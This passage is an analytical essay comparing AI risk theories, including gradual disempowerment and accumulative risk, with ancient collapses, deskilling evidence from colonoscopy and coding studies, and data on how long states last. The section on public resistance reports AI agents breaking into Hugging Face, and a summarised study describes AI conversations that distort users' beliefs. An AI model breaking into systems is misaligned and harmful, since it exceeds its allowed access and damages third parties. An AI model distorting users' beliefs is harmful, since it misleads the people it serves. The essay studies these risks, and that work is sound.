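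Suppose that each year AI does 4 units of new damage to a society, and the society repairs 20 percent of the existing damage when there is very little of it. The outcome depends on how the public's reaction changes that repair rate as damage builds up.

| Repair rate as damage grows | Level at which damage settles | After a sudden shock of 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 20 | Damage returns to 20 |
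| Falls by 1 point for every 5 units of damage | About 28 | Damage keeps growing |
| Rises by 1 point for every 5 units of damage | About 17 | Damage returns to about 17 |

The falling rate represents Kasirzadeh's view that accumulating harm makes a society less able to correct itself. With a falling rate, the society looks only slightly worse off than the others until the shock, but can't recover once damage passes about 72 units. The rising rate represents successful mobilisation, as Jedlička envisages it. Nobody has measured which rate is more realistic, and a real society might switch from one to the other.

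Jedlička's criticism is too sweeping, because Kasirzadeh does not ignore reaction altogether. Her diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens who resist surveillance and people who riot after the blackouts. But in her examples resistance only makes things worse, since governments respond with more surveillance and the riots add to the disorder. She still needs to explain why resistance would keep failing.

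Kulveit and colleagues could better answer that resistance needs leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a revolt often succeeds when soldiers refuse to fire on the crowd. AI could replace both the workers and the soldiers. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues assume security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution. His own examples partly support them, since he says the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also concedes that a government might suppress unrest and emerge stronger, or that unrest might come only after a long decline.

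They can also answer his point about differences between countries. A country that kept people in work might fall behind one that did not, and then face pressure to do the same as its rival. The strength of that pressure is unclear, because countries can agree on common rules, and a rich country may choose to give up some growth.

These replies make the timing of resistance crucial. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the problem until later, when people will understand it better and can use AI to help solve it. But if the theory is correct, people will have less leverage later, so their best chance of winning lasting protections is while employers and governments still need them.

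### Work and culture so far

Labour's share of US national income has fallen over recent decades, which gives some support to the claim that workers' economic position is weakening. But the decline began long before today's AI, and the share can fall even while total pay rises, if profits rise faster. The share also greatly understates how much the economy still needs people, because output would fall by far more than that share if every employee stopped work.

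Young workers would probably be among the first affected, because firms can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to employment in less exposed jobs. Employment of more experienced workers in the most exposed jobs had held steady or grown.

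These results are consistent with AI having an early effect on new workers, although economic changes unrelated to AI may also have contributed. They fall far short of showing that employers can do without people.

Evidence from music streaming supports the view that people can still steer culture through their choices when AI dominates production. The streaming service Deezer has reported that fully AI-generated tracks make up a large and growing share of its uploads but only a small share of what people play. However, Deezer helps listeners by labelling these tracks and keeping them out of its recommendations.

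People may be less careful when AI advises them on their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the AI might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. Some users asked for word-for-word scripts for romantic messages and seemed to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it and said the messages did not sound like them.

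Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Users rated moderate and severe cases more favorably than the average conversation, which casts doubt on the idea that consumers will protect themselves. If companies train models on these ratings, they may make the problem worse.

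Sharma and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the theory of gradual disempowerment, suggest that work could drift away from human values while humans still hold the jobs. This could happen if people who let AI make their judgements outcompete people who don't. The study's data show that some people hand over such judgements, but not that doing so gives them an advantage.

### Public resistance so far

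The public has pushed back. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that far more Americans were mainly concerned than mainly excited about the growing use of AI. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. Four days later, California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times.

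These cases are evidence that a society would resist disempowerment, even though the courts have yet to decide them. They are weaker evidence about what would happen later, because today's governments still rely heavily on people's work and taxes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, relies on people keeping the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that people will legally keep these rights and still doubt that governments will respond when people use them.

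People are also going to court to oppose restraint in AI development. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies in September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. This fits Jedlička's expectation that AI will divide the public.

A similar struggle is taking place over legislation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict general-purpose AI models' access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover, The Next Web reported. But The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. In the United States, Anthropic circulated its own draft AI law in Congress. When the draft leaked in October, safety advocates called it weaker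 than the main bill already in Congress, and the company promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

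## The loss of skills after specialised production ends

People who rely on others to do a job get out of practice, and they may be unable to do it themselves if the arrangement ends. Ward-Perkins believes this happened across the Roman West, and that it helps to explain why many people ended up poorer than their pre-Roman ancestors. Dependence on AI could cause the same loss of skills, known as deskilling. The evidence on AI covers only a few years, though it is more precise than the Roman evidence, which spans centuries but is hard to interpret.

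### How specialisation could leave people helpless

*The Danger of Specialization* (Laudator Temporis Acti, 2021) reprints a passage from a book by Ward-Perkins, who argues that bulk production made Roman goods both cheap and good. Such production needed skilled manufacturers, a transport network, and a large, scattered population of customers with money to spend. The trade also relied on hundreds of other people who maintained the coins, roads, boats and inns. Once good pots from far away were cheap enough for everyone, local potters lost their customers, and their skills and small trading networks disappeared.

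Specialised production worked well in stable times. But when trade broke down, or people became too poor to buy goods, nobody nearby could make replacements. Ward-Perkins thinks a simpler economy, made up of districts that each supplied themselves, would have come through the same troubles damaged but recognisable. He is explaining how far the economy fell, and he links the start of the fall to the end of the empire. He also compares the Romans with modern people, who do far narrower jobs and, he says, could not meet their own needs locally even in an emergency.

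### Pots, tiles and coins

Pottery is the best evidence for this, because broken pots survive in the ground and archaeologists can tell their date and origin from their shape and clay. According to Ward-Perkins, a peasant in northern Italy in the Roman period might eat from tableware made near Naples, keep liquids in a North African jar and sleep under a tiled roof. Western Europe did not again have pottery that was as good, as plentiful and as available to the poor until perhaps the fourteenth century.

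The loss was most severe in Britain. Ward-Perkins reports in *A Return to Prehistory?* that potters there stopped using the wheel in the early fifth century and did not use it again for almost 300 years. Builders stopped using mortared stone and brick, and coins largely went out of use. Southern Britain had silver coins, regional pottery industries and coastal trading settlements even before the Roman conquest of AD 43. After the collapse, it did not reliably have them again until about 700, when a wheel-made pottery industry began at Ipswich and trading towns grew up at Southampton and London.

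The rich could still get fine things. The ruler buried at Sutton Hoo, in East Anglia, in the early seventh century had superb gold jewellery made in Britain, and also a pottery bottle that a Roman peasant would have found unremarkable. The bottle was probably a prized import, because it was made on a wheel.

The bottle complicates the argument about lost skills. People abroad still knew how to use a potter's wheel, so a British ruler could have brought in a potter, yet the craft did not return for generations. Ward-Perkins suggests that too few customers remained to support any specialist potter, though he admits that this is hard to believe. If he is right, the craft's absence was due more to a lack of buyers than to a lack of knowledge.

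Britain also fits poorly with the claim that specialisation makes a fall worse. The Mediterranean economy was more specialised, yet it kept some trade, towns, coins and regional industries. Ward-Perkins replies that the Mediterranean started from a higher level and so may have fallen just as far. He adds that parts of Italy also ended up below their pre-Roman level. But he also notes that a complex economy came and went more or less with Roman power in the northern provinces, while the Mediterranean had one long before Rome mattered. Britain may have fallen so far because it depended on the Roman state rather than because its people were especially specialised.

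Pottery can also be misleading evidence, because people who switch to wooden bowls and timber houses leave less for archaeologists to find, and a poor village can look like an empty one. Devereaux accepts this in *Rome*, an essay on his blog ACOUP, but thinks the decline is too large and consistent to be an illusion. In one survey near Rome, the number of sites fell by three-quarters. Estimates he reproduces suggest that Italy did not regain its population of AD 164 until about 1250.

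The skeletal evidence is harder to fit into this account. Devereaux first reported that people became much shorter in the fifth century, then added a note about a larger study that found the opposite. Health seems to have improved as the population fell, probably because disease spreads less easily among fewer people who trade less. People could therefore have had worse housing and supplies than their Roman ancestors but still have been taller.

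### Lead in the Greenland ice

Smelting silver ore releases lead into the air, and some of the lead from Roman furnaces fell with the snow on Greenland. McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice*, melted 423 metres of ice core and measured its lead at a resolution of about 12 samples a year for the Roman era. Earlier researchers had relied on 18 samples for 1,900 years. The team dated the ice to within a year or two by counting annual layers, then used an atmospheric model to estimate Europe's lead emissions.

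Emissions rose rapidly from 17 BC and stayed high until the 160s, at nearly four times the level of the Roman Republic's last decades. They plunged when the plague of 165 struck. In the third century they reached their lowest point since 900 BC, and the first major recovery did not come until about 750.

The plunge came more than two centuries before the Goths invaded Italy in 401, so the end of the Western Empire cannot have caused it. This weakens the view that the loss of the state caused the whole economic decline. McConnell and colleagues attribute the plunge to lower demand and to people dying in or fleeing the mining districts. They infer from the lasting drop that Roman society had little resilience.

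However, lead is a better measure of silver mining than of general prosperity. From the late third century the government relied mainly on gold and copper-alloy coins, so it needed less silver even if farms and potteries were thriving. Heather could therefore still be right that total output peaked in the fourth century. The record also exaggerates changes in German mining because, in the model, lead from one district east of the Rhine reached Greenland up to five times as readily as lead from southern Spain. Low emissions don't prove that miners had forgotten how to smelt, since demand from mints may have fallen.

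### Writing in Greece

The loss of writing in Mycenaean Greece was more complete. Its scribes used Linear B, a script whose signs stand mostly for syllables. The surviving tablets are palace records of goods, land and workers, with no letters, laws or poems among them. When the palaces fell, the scribes lost their employers, and nobody had a reason to train new scribes. Greeks did not write again until about 800 BC, some four centuries later, when they adapted the Phoenician alphabet.

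Fires in the palaces baked many of the clay tablets and so preserved them, but later Greeks could not read the script, Linear B, which scholars deciphered only in 1952. Greek farmers, weavers and potters kept working after the palaces had gone. Pottery skills survived the loss of writing because villagers still needed pots, and around 1050 BC potters even adopted a faster wheel.

### What carried on

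The Roman West also kept a great deal. People in Gaul, Spain and Italy went on speaking Latin, which slowly became French, Spanish and Italian. The Church survived and grew stronger. Roman law outlasted the Roman state, and in 506 the Visigothic king Alaric II issued a shortened collection of it for his Roman subjects. Since the 1970s many historians have used such evidence to argue that the Roman world changed gradually, without a catastrophe. Devereaux accepts much of their case on language and religion but thinks ordinary people's material lives became far worse.

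Both can be true because these skills relied on different things. Parents can teach children to speak without merchants, and the Church trained its own clergy, but specialist potters needed distant customers with money and safe roads to reach them.

### Doctors who work with AI

The most direct evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after.

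The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined with the software off. The drop is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. With the software on, the rate was 25.3 percent, which was also lower than the doctors' unaided rate a few months earlier, though that difference may be due to chance.

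The study had no comparison clinics without AI, so something else that changed that winter, such as the workload, could be responsible. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. They still found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, which is somewhat reassuring.

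*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A Norwegian trial, reported by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found none. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

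| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that these doctors were as skilled without it afterwards as they had been before using it.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm fades once the AI is gone. The Polish doctors may have become less attentive without becoming less able. That would help long-term recovery, but doctors would still perform worst on the first day after a hospital's AI suddenly failed. Neither study covers doctors who have worked with AI for ten years or who trained with it from the start.

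### Programmers and students

Learners may be more vulnerable, because they can miss the chance to acquire a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, reports that those with AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and saved no significant time. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill developers need to check an AI's code. The study had only 52 participants, and those who delegated to the AI scored lowest, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out.

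In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI finished one task in 5.9 minutes on average, while the others took 11.4. But only 48 percent of the AI users could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85 percent of the others. This is a weak test of skill, because people remember what they wrote themselves better, but the AI users also did worse on the retention quiz as a whole.

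The largest study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), analysed 3.2 million mathematics exercises on an online learning platform. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but not a problem that involves moving a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. Fifth-graders showed no detectable change.

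In supervised tests without AI, college students' odds of solving a word problem also fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have had a 70 percent chance of success would have about a 64 percent chance. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and the fall in the odds could plausibly be from 2 to 44 percent.

Experiments have also produced conflicting results. In trials with 1,222 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found that those who had used AI did worse without it afterwards and were more likely to give up. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with AI did better on a later test without it. They learned about a quarter more in a single session, and a smaller gain remained a week later.

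Whether people lose skills when they use AI seems to depend largely on whether they still do the thinking themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students in which an ordinary chatbot lowered later exam scores by 17 percent, while a version that gave hints did no detectable harm. Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across a population.

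Organisations may not notice if their workers are losing skills. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people scored higher with AI than they later did alone. An employer who measures only assisted work cannot see this difference.

### When nobody new learns the job

A profession can also die out because too few new members join, even if its existing members forget nothing. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-old software developers fell by about 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, and that schools offering short coding courses have shrunk sharply. It warns that firms that stop hiring juniors now will have no senior developers in five to ten years.

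The danger is real, but it would probably take longer to develop. Suppose a profession has 3,000 members with 30-year careers, so that 100 people normally join and 100 retire each year. The table shows what happens if hiring stops.

| Years without hiring | Members left | Average experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 15 years |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20 years |
| 20 | 1,000 | 25 years |
| 29 | 100 | 29.5 years |

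For most of this time the staff would look more skilled than ever, because only veterans would be left. The later hiring resumed, the fewer veterans there would be to teach new staff, and the sooner they would retire. A developer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) calls the problem a "Catch-22" because using AI well takes an experienced engineer, but engineers gain experience by doing the work that AI now does.

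### A hobby loses its community

Volunteers who decompile old video games, recreating their source code from the finished programs, have seen AI overtake them within months. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that decompiling a game used to take a team years. The website decomp.dev tracked dozens of these projects. Its founder, Luke Street, announced its closure in October 2026 because, he wrote, AI had broken the community aspect of the work.

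Street accepts that AI can greatly speed up decompilation. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* recounts his complaint that people were copying unfinished projects and completing them with AI against the wishes of those who had started them. Others rushed out barely working versions of games while volunteers were still decompiling them. The site's progress meters had motivated people when every fraction of a percent took real effort, but they meant little once anyone could buy progress. McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some communities have given up altogether.

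The volunteers still know how to do the work, much of their code is public, and the site will keep its records of existing projects, as Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026) reports. But a newcomer now has less reason to learn to do the work by hand and fewer people to learn from. Unlike the British potters, who lost their customers, these volunteers are losing their role while the output of decompiled games grows. If AI became unavailable next year, they could probably start again, but in twenty years few people might remember how. A hobby is a weak guide to hospitals or power companies, because those can pay people to stay in practice.

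### What makes a lost skill recoverable

A skill is easier to recover if some people still practise it, records survive, tools survive, and there is enough demand to make the effort worthwhile. The cases above differ in all four respects.

| Skill | Practitioners | Records | Tools | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel-made pottery in Britain | Only abroad | Probably none | Simple to build | Too little until about 700 | Back after almost 300 years |
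| Writing in Greece | Only abroad, in other scripts | Tablets nobody could read | Simple to make | Little after the palaces fell | Back after about 400 years, in a new script |
| Latin in Gaul, Spain and Italy | Almost everyone | Many | None needed | Constant | Never lost |
| Decompiling games by hand | Still available | Extensive | Intact | Falling | Recoverable for now |

In both cases where a skill disappeared, people abroad could have taught it, or a substitute, long before anyone took it up again. Lack of demand was probably a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge. This is encouraging for a society that loses AI, because people would want medicine, software and electricity as much as before. But they would want them immediately, and training people to provide them takes years.

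Modern records would shorten the training needed to recover lost skills. Textbooks, manuals, filmed operations and public code exist in many copies and in languages that billions of people can read. They help most when learners can check their own work, as a programmer can by running a program.

Records help much less with tacit skill, which practitioners have but cannot fully put into words. A book can describe an adenoma, but doctors learn to notice one by examining patients. Pedersen and colleagues cite research finding that trainees need about 325 colonoscopies on men, or 539 on women, to reach an adequate detection rate. Fan cites economists who worry that automating junior tasks removes the main way people learn such skills at work.

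AI may learn some of this tacit skill, but that would not help while the AI was down. If an organisation let AI do the work, keep the documentation and run the tools, one failure could take away its practitioners, records and tools together. AI can also make people better at a job by coaching them. In another trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by nearly a full standard deviation.

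Regular work without AI would keep people in practice and reveal whether they were getting worse. The Polish researchers could detect the fall in the doctors' performance only because the clinics still switched the software off on some days.

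## How much the historical record can show about AI

The collapses of Late Bronze Age societies and the Western Roman Empire are good evidence that a rich, well-connected society can break down, and that a state that loses revenue can lose the means to win it back. But they can't show how often this happens. Historians often study these societies because they collapsed, and a sample chosen that way leaves out societies that had the same troubles and survived.

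Features that collapsed societies share are weak evidence about what caused the collapses. Suppose 80 percent of large ancient societies depended heavily on trade with their neighbours, and that this had no effect on whether they collapsed. About 80 percent of the collapsed societies would then have depended on trade too, and two picked at random would both have done so about 64 percent of the time, even though the dependence was harmless. Societies that lasted, such as Egypt, Assyria and the Eastern Roman Empire, offer some comparison, but they are few and each differed from its neighbours in many ways.

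In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, points out that Jared Diamond's popular book *Collapse* relies on five cases, four of them small, isolated communities. Kemp finds the Late Bronze Age more relevant to the modern world because its states had close political and trading ties. He adds that hundreds of other cases still need considering.

### Do states become more fragile with age?

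*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger sample. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), the sample included 324 states from MOROS, a database Kemp built, and 291 societies from Seshat, a database maintained by archaeologists and historians. The researchers left out modern states, partly because nobody can measure the lifespan of a state that still exists.

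They applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death. For each age, they calculated what share of the states that had lasted that long ended soon afterwards. Plotting this share against age gives a hazard curve, which is flat if age makes no difference. The curve for humans climbs steeply because a person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

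The risk of a state ending rose steeply over about the first two centuries and then levelled off. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that the risk did not change with age, as Kemp recounts in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). The 200 years in the headline of Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) is roughly the age at which the risk stops rising, not a typical lifespan. In his book, Kemp gives the average lifespan as 326 years, or 155 for empires larger than a million square kilometres.

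Tainter's theory has lacked a test of whether societies become more likely to collapse as returns on complexity fall. The curve offers some evidence on this, but it only partly fits the theory. Scheffer and colleagues suggest growing complexity as one explanation, along with environmental damage, inequality and institutions that exploit the population, and the curve can't be used to distinguish between them. The risk also stops rising after two centuries, and nothing in Tainter's theory explains why it would stop while returns keep falling.

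The rise in states' risk of ending as they age may come from gaps in the records. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (Wand, 2024) points out that short-lived states leave fewer traces, so databases may miss many of them and make young states look safer than they were. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It starts with 1,000 states, each with a 40 percent chance of ending in any century, whatever its age. It assumes that historians know of a quarter of the states that ended in their first century, three-quarters of those that ended in their second, and all those that lasted longer.

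| Century of the state's life | States that ended | Of these, known to historians | True risk | Risk according to the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 100 | 40% | 16% |
| Second | 240 | 180 | 40% | 33% |
| Third | 144 | 144 | 40% | 40% |
| Fourth | 86 | 86 | 40% | 40% |

In the records, the risk seems to rise for two centuries and then level off, although the actual risk is constant. Wand fitted a smoother version of this model to the real data. It matched MOROS essentially as well as the ageing model did, and Seshat slightly less well. Seshat's researchers mostly sampled at 100-year intervals, so they could easily miss a state that rose and fell between two samples. Wand presents this as a warning about historical data, not a refutation of the study.

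Scheffer and colleagues also have some evidence of ageing that doesn't depend on counting states. The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and Resilience reports that each recovery was slower than the one before. Slowing recovery is a common sign that a system is losing resilience. But Resource notes that such data don't exist for most pre-modern states.

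### Why the end of a state is not a collapse

Even with complete records, the hazard curve would not measure collapse in Tainter's sense. In MOROS, a state ends when its form, function or sovereignty changes significantly. Kemp explains that this covers complete breakdowns, but also Rome's change from republic to empire and one Chinese dynasty replacing another after a coup. Rome was at least as complex under its first emperor as under the republic.

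A change of regime also resets the measured age to zero. A new Chinese dynasty that took over its predecessor's officials, tax registers and canals would count as new, even if its organisation was centuries old. The curve therefore describes how regimes age, while Tainter's theory is about the underlying organisation, which can outlive several regimes.

MOROS also leaves out some of the best-known collapses, including those of the Indus Valley civilization, the Maya and Minoan Crete. These were among the 30 societies Kemp excluded because he could not be sure they were states, or because experts disagreed too much about their dates. He hopes later versions will separate real collapses from changes of ruling elite.

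Many other states end because a neighbour absorbs them. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, simulated the agrarian states of the Old World. In his model, only 30 percent collapsed from within, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest simulated empires all collapsed internally, because few rivals were strong enough to invade them. A simulation can't establish how common each ending really was, but it shows how misleading it could be to count all 324 endings as collapses.

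### How past crises ended

*All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) describes CrisisDB, a database of 168 periods of turmoil from prehistory to the industrial age. The researchers built it to avoid relying on a few famous cases such as the fall of Rome. It records when each crisis took place and what happened in it. Collapse is only one of the consequences it tracks, and the records that Seshat publishes also list decline, epidemics and downward mobility.

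Jehn's *What Factors Allow Societies to Survive a Crisis* summarises an earlier version of the study, in which only about 5 percent of crises led to some kind of collapse and about half led to civil war. The median crisis lasted 22 years, though some ended within a year and others lasted more than two centuries.

Five percent of 168 is about eight cases, too few to show which kinds of society are most at risk. The 5 percent figure is also the risk from a single crisis, and a society may go through many. If each of ten crises had an independent 5 percent chance of causing collapse, the overall chance of collapse would be about 40 percent.

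Hoyer and colleagues found the consequences of crises largely unpredictable and concluded that there is no typical crisis. In *Navigating polycrisis* (2023), Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues had already described how similar environmental shocks led to unrest or collapse in some societies while others kept functioning, depending partly on their institutions. The severity of a shock is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome by itself.

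Some societies under great pressure avoided a breakdown. Complexity Science Hub's *When Collapse Wasn’t Inevitable* describes four that did so through reform: early republican Rome, England during the Chartists' campaign for the vote, Russia in the mid-nineteenth century, and the United States in the Progressive Era. In each, many of the powerful accepted some loss of wealth or privilege, and the state could enforce broad reforms. But the researchers chose these four because they succeeded, which is the same selection problem in reverse. All four had also gained territory in the preceding decades, which helped to pay for reform. Russia's respite ended with the revolution of 1917.

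### How many people died

A collapse that destroys a state may do much less harm to its population. Tainter reports estimates that Mycenaean Greece lost 75 to 90 percent of its population, which is close to the 87.5 percent fall in the number of occupied settlements. But the number of settlements is a good measure of population only if their average size stayed the same and archaeologists were as likely to find later settlements as earlier ones. If the later settlements were twice as large on average, the population loss would be 75 percent. If archaeologists had also found only half as large a share of them, the loss would be 50 percent.

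Kemp gives a reason to expect such gaps. People who move from cities to the countryside leave fewer traces, so archaeologists struggle to distinguish them from those who died. Even an 87.5 percent population loss is only about 1 percent a year if spread evenly over two centuries. Emigration and a small excess of deaths over births could cause that without any single disaster.

In the West, the city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, a loss of 97 percent. But Kemp puts the whole empire's peak population at 60 to 70 million, so the city's loss was only about 1.5 percent of that total, even if it was all due to deaths rather than people leaving. Changes in the countryside, where about 90 percent of people lived, matter far more and are much harder to see.

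Disease makes it even harder to work out how many deaths the political collapse caused. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Kyle Harper agreed that bubonic plague caused the two great dips in human population over the past few thousand years. The earlier of these pandemics began in 541, when the West had been without an emperor for 65 years, and it also struck the surviving Eastern Empire. The plague would probably have killed many people in the West under any government.

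### Whether the survivors lived better

Kemp argues that collapse has often been good for many of the people who lived through it. He calls early states "Goliaths", meaning collections of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control their energy and labour. He estimates that the Roman Empire enslaved 100 to 200 million people over its history. When such a state ended, peasants could be freed from taxes and conscription, and slaves from their owners.

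Kemp also thinks that historians have relied too much on accounts by the rich, who had the most to lose. When Egypt's Old Kingdom fell in about 2181 BC, a governor named Ankhtifi claimed in his tomb inscription that hungry people in Upper Egypt were eating their children. Kemp finds little evidence of mass starvation. Ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common, and another lament dwells more on commoners getting rich than on hunger. Richer tombs are only indirect evidence that people lived better, but they count against the inscription's picture of general ruin.

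The evidence from Roman skeletons is less clear. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, reports that by the end of the Western Empire people were 8 centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and that people in the Mediterranean began to grow taller again only after Rome declined. But *Health and Wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019), a larger study that led Devereaux to correct his account, found that health worsened until the first century AD and improved from then on. The improvement therefore began some three centuries before the West lost its provinces, so the collapse can't have started it. The collapse may have sped it up, since a chart in *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire* shows a dramatic rise in height after AD 400.

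Burial customs may also bias the skeletal evidence. Rich Romans tended to cremate their dead, so skeletons from that period may come disproportionately from the poor, as Devereaux points out in *Collections* (2022). Even if the survivors of a collapse were healthier, that would not make the collapse good for the population as a whole. Average living standards could rise after a catastrophe if half the people died and the rest had twice as much land each.

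Kemp has better data on Somalia, which lost its central government in 1991. Over the next decade, deaths in childbirth fell by 30 percent, infant mortality by 24 percent and extreme poverty by almost 20 percent. School enrolment and adult literacy got worse, but most other indicators improved, even relative to neighbouring countries. That comparison is fairly good evidence that Somalis gained from the fall of a brutal regime. However, Somalia is a poor guide to a worldwide collapse, because the rest of the world went on making medicines and growing food.

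Kemp accepts that past collapses could bring violence, displacement and heavy loss of life, and he thinks a modern collapse would be worse. According to Wismayer, Kemp compares modern society to a "rungless ladder", on which people have further to fall the higher they climb.

### Which AI failures resemble an ancient collapse

| | Ancient collapse | Loss of AI services | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
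|---|---|---|---|---|
| What fails | The state's power to tax, defend and supply | Systems that do specialised work | Many institutions, weakened little by little | People's influence over institutions |
| Pace | Years to more than a century | Minutes or hours | Years, then a sudden break | Years or decades |
| Complexity | Falls | Falls if people can't take over the work | Falls after the final shock | Persists or grows |
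| Likeness to an ancient collapse | | Close, if the loss lasts | Partial | Slight |

A lasting loss of AI services would be the AI failure most similar to an ancient collapse. Specialised work would stop while people still needed what it produced, and the damage would depend on whether anyone could do the work in a simpler way. But the order of events would differ. Mycenaean scribes stopped writing because the palaces that employed them had gone, while losing AI would be more like losing the scribes while the palace still stood. Unlike a fallen palace, a ministry that kept its budget and authority could hire and train people to do the work.

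Accumulative risk has the same basic structure as many explanations of ancient collapse. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the hazard-curve study, told Washington State University that droughts and other catastrophes are often only triggers, and that a society's internal dynamics determine whether they take effect. Kasirzadeh makes much the same argument about AI.

The likeness is weaker in the details. In her scenario the damage builds up over about 15 years, whereas pre-modern states seem to have taken about two centuries to reach their highest risk. She also expects harms to reinforce one another. If crises generally worked that way, their bad consequences should tend to occur together, but Hoyer and colleagues found no correlation between them. This finding is only indirect evidence against her, because it concerns consequences during and after a crisis, while her argument is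 mainly about the harms that come before.

Gradual disempowerment would not be a collapse in Tainter's sense, because complexity would persist or grow. It would not appear in MOROS either, because no state would have ended. MOROS measures how long states last, so a state that ignored its people for a thousand years would count as unusually successful.

If Kemp is right, the rise of states is a closer precedent for disempowerment than their fall. He traces that rise to three conditions, which Wismayer sets out:

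- Some resources, such as grain, were easy to see, store and seize.
- A few people could monopolise the best weapons.
- The population could not easily move away.

Kemp sees modern equivalents in data, autonomous drones and mass surveillance, and he uses the name "Silicon Goliath" for a future in which algorithmic systems crush democracy. The precedent is imperfect because every early state needed its farmers, while a state that relies on AI might not need its people's labor.

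### What has changed since antiquity

When an ancient society collapsed, its neighbors usually survived and could preserve its crafts or take over abandoned land. If a failure struck every country at once, no country would be left to do this. Countries still use different AI models and depend on them to different degrees, so a worldwide failure would probably have to start with something they all share, such as the supply of chips.

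Failures can also spread much faster now. Kemp writes that China's Han dynasty fell within five years of a small uprising, and that the Western Roman Empire and the Bronze Age states each took just under a century to break up. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of computers in 78 minutes. People in a slow collapse had time to move, plant crops or find a new ruler. But recovery can also be faster now, since engineers can distribute a software repair as quickly as a fault.

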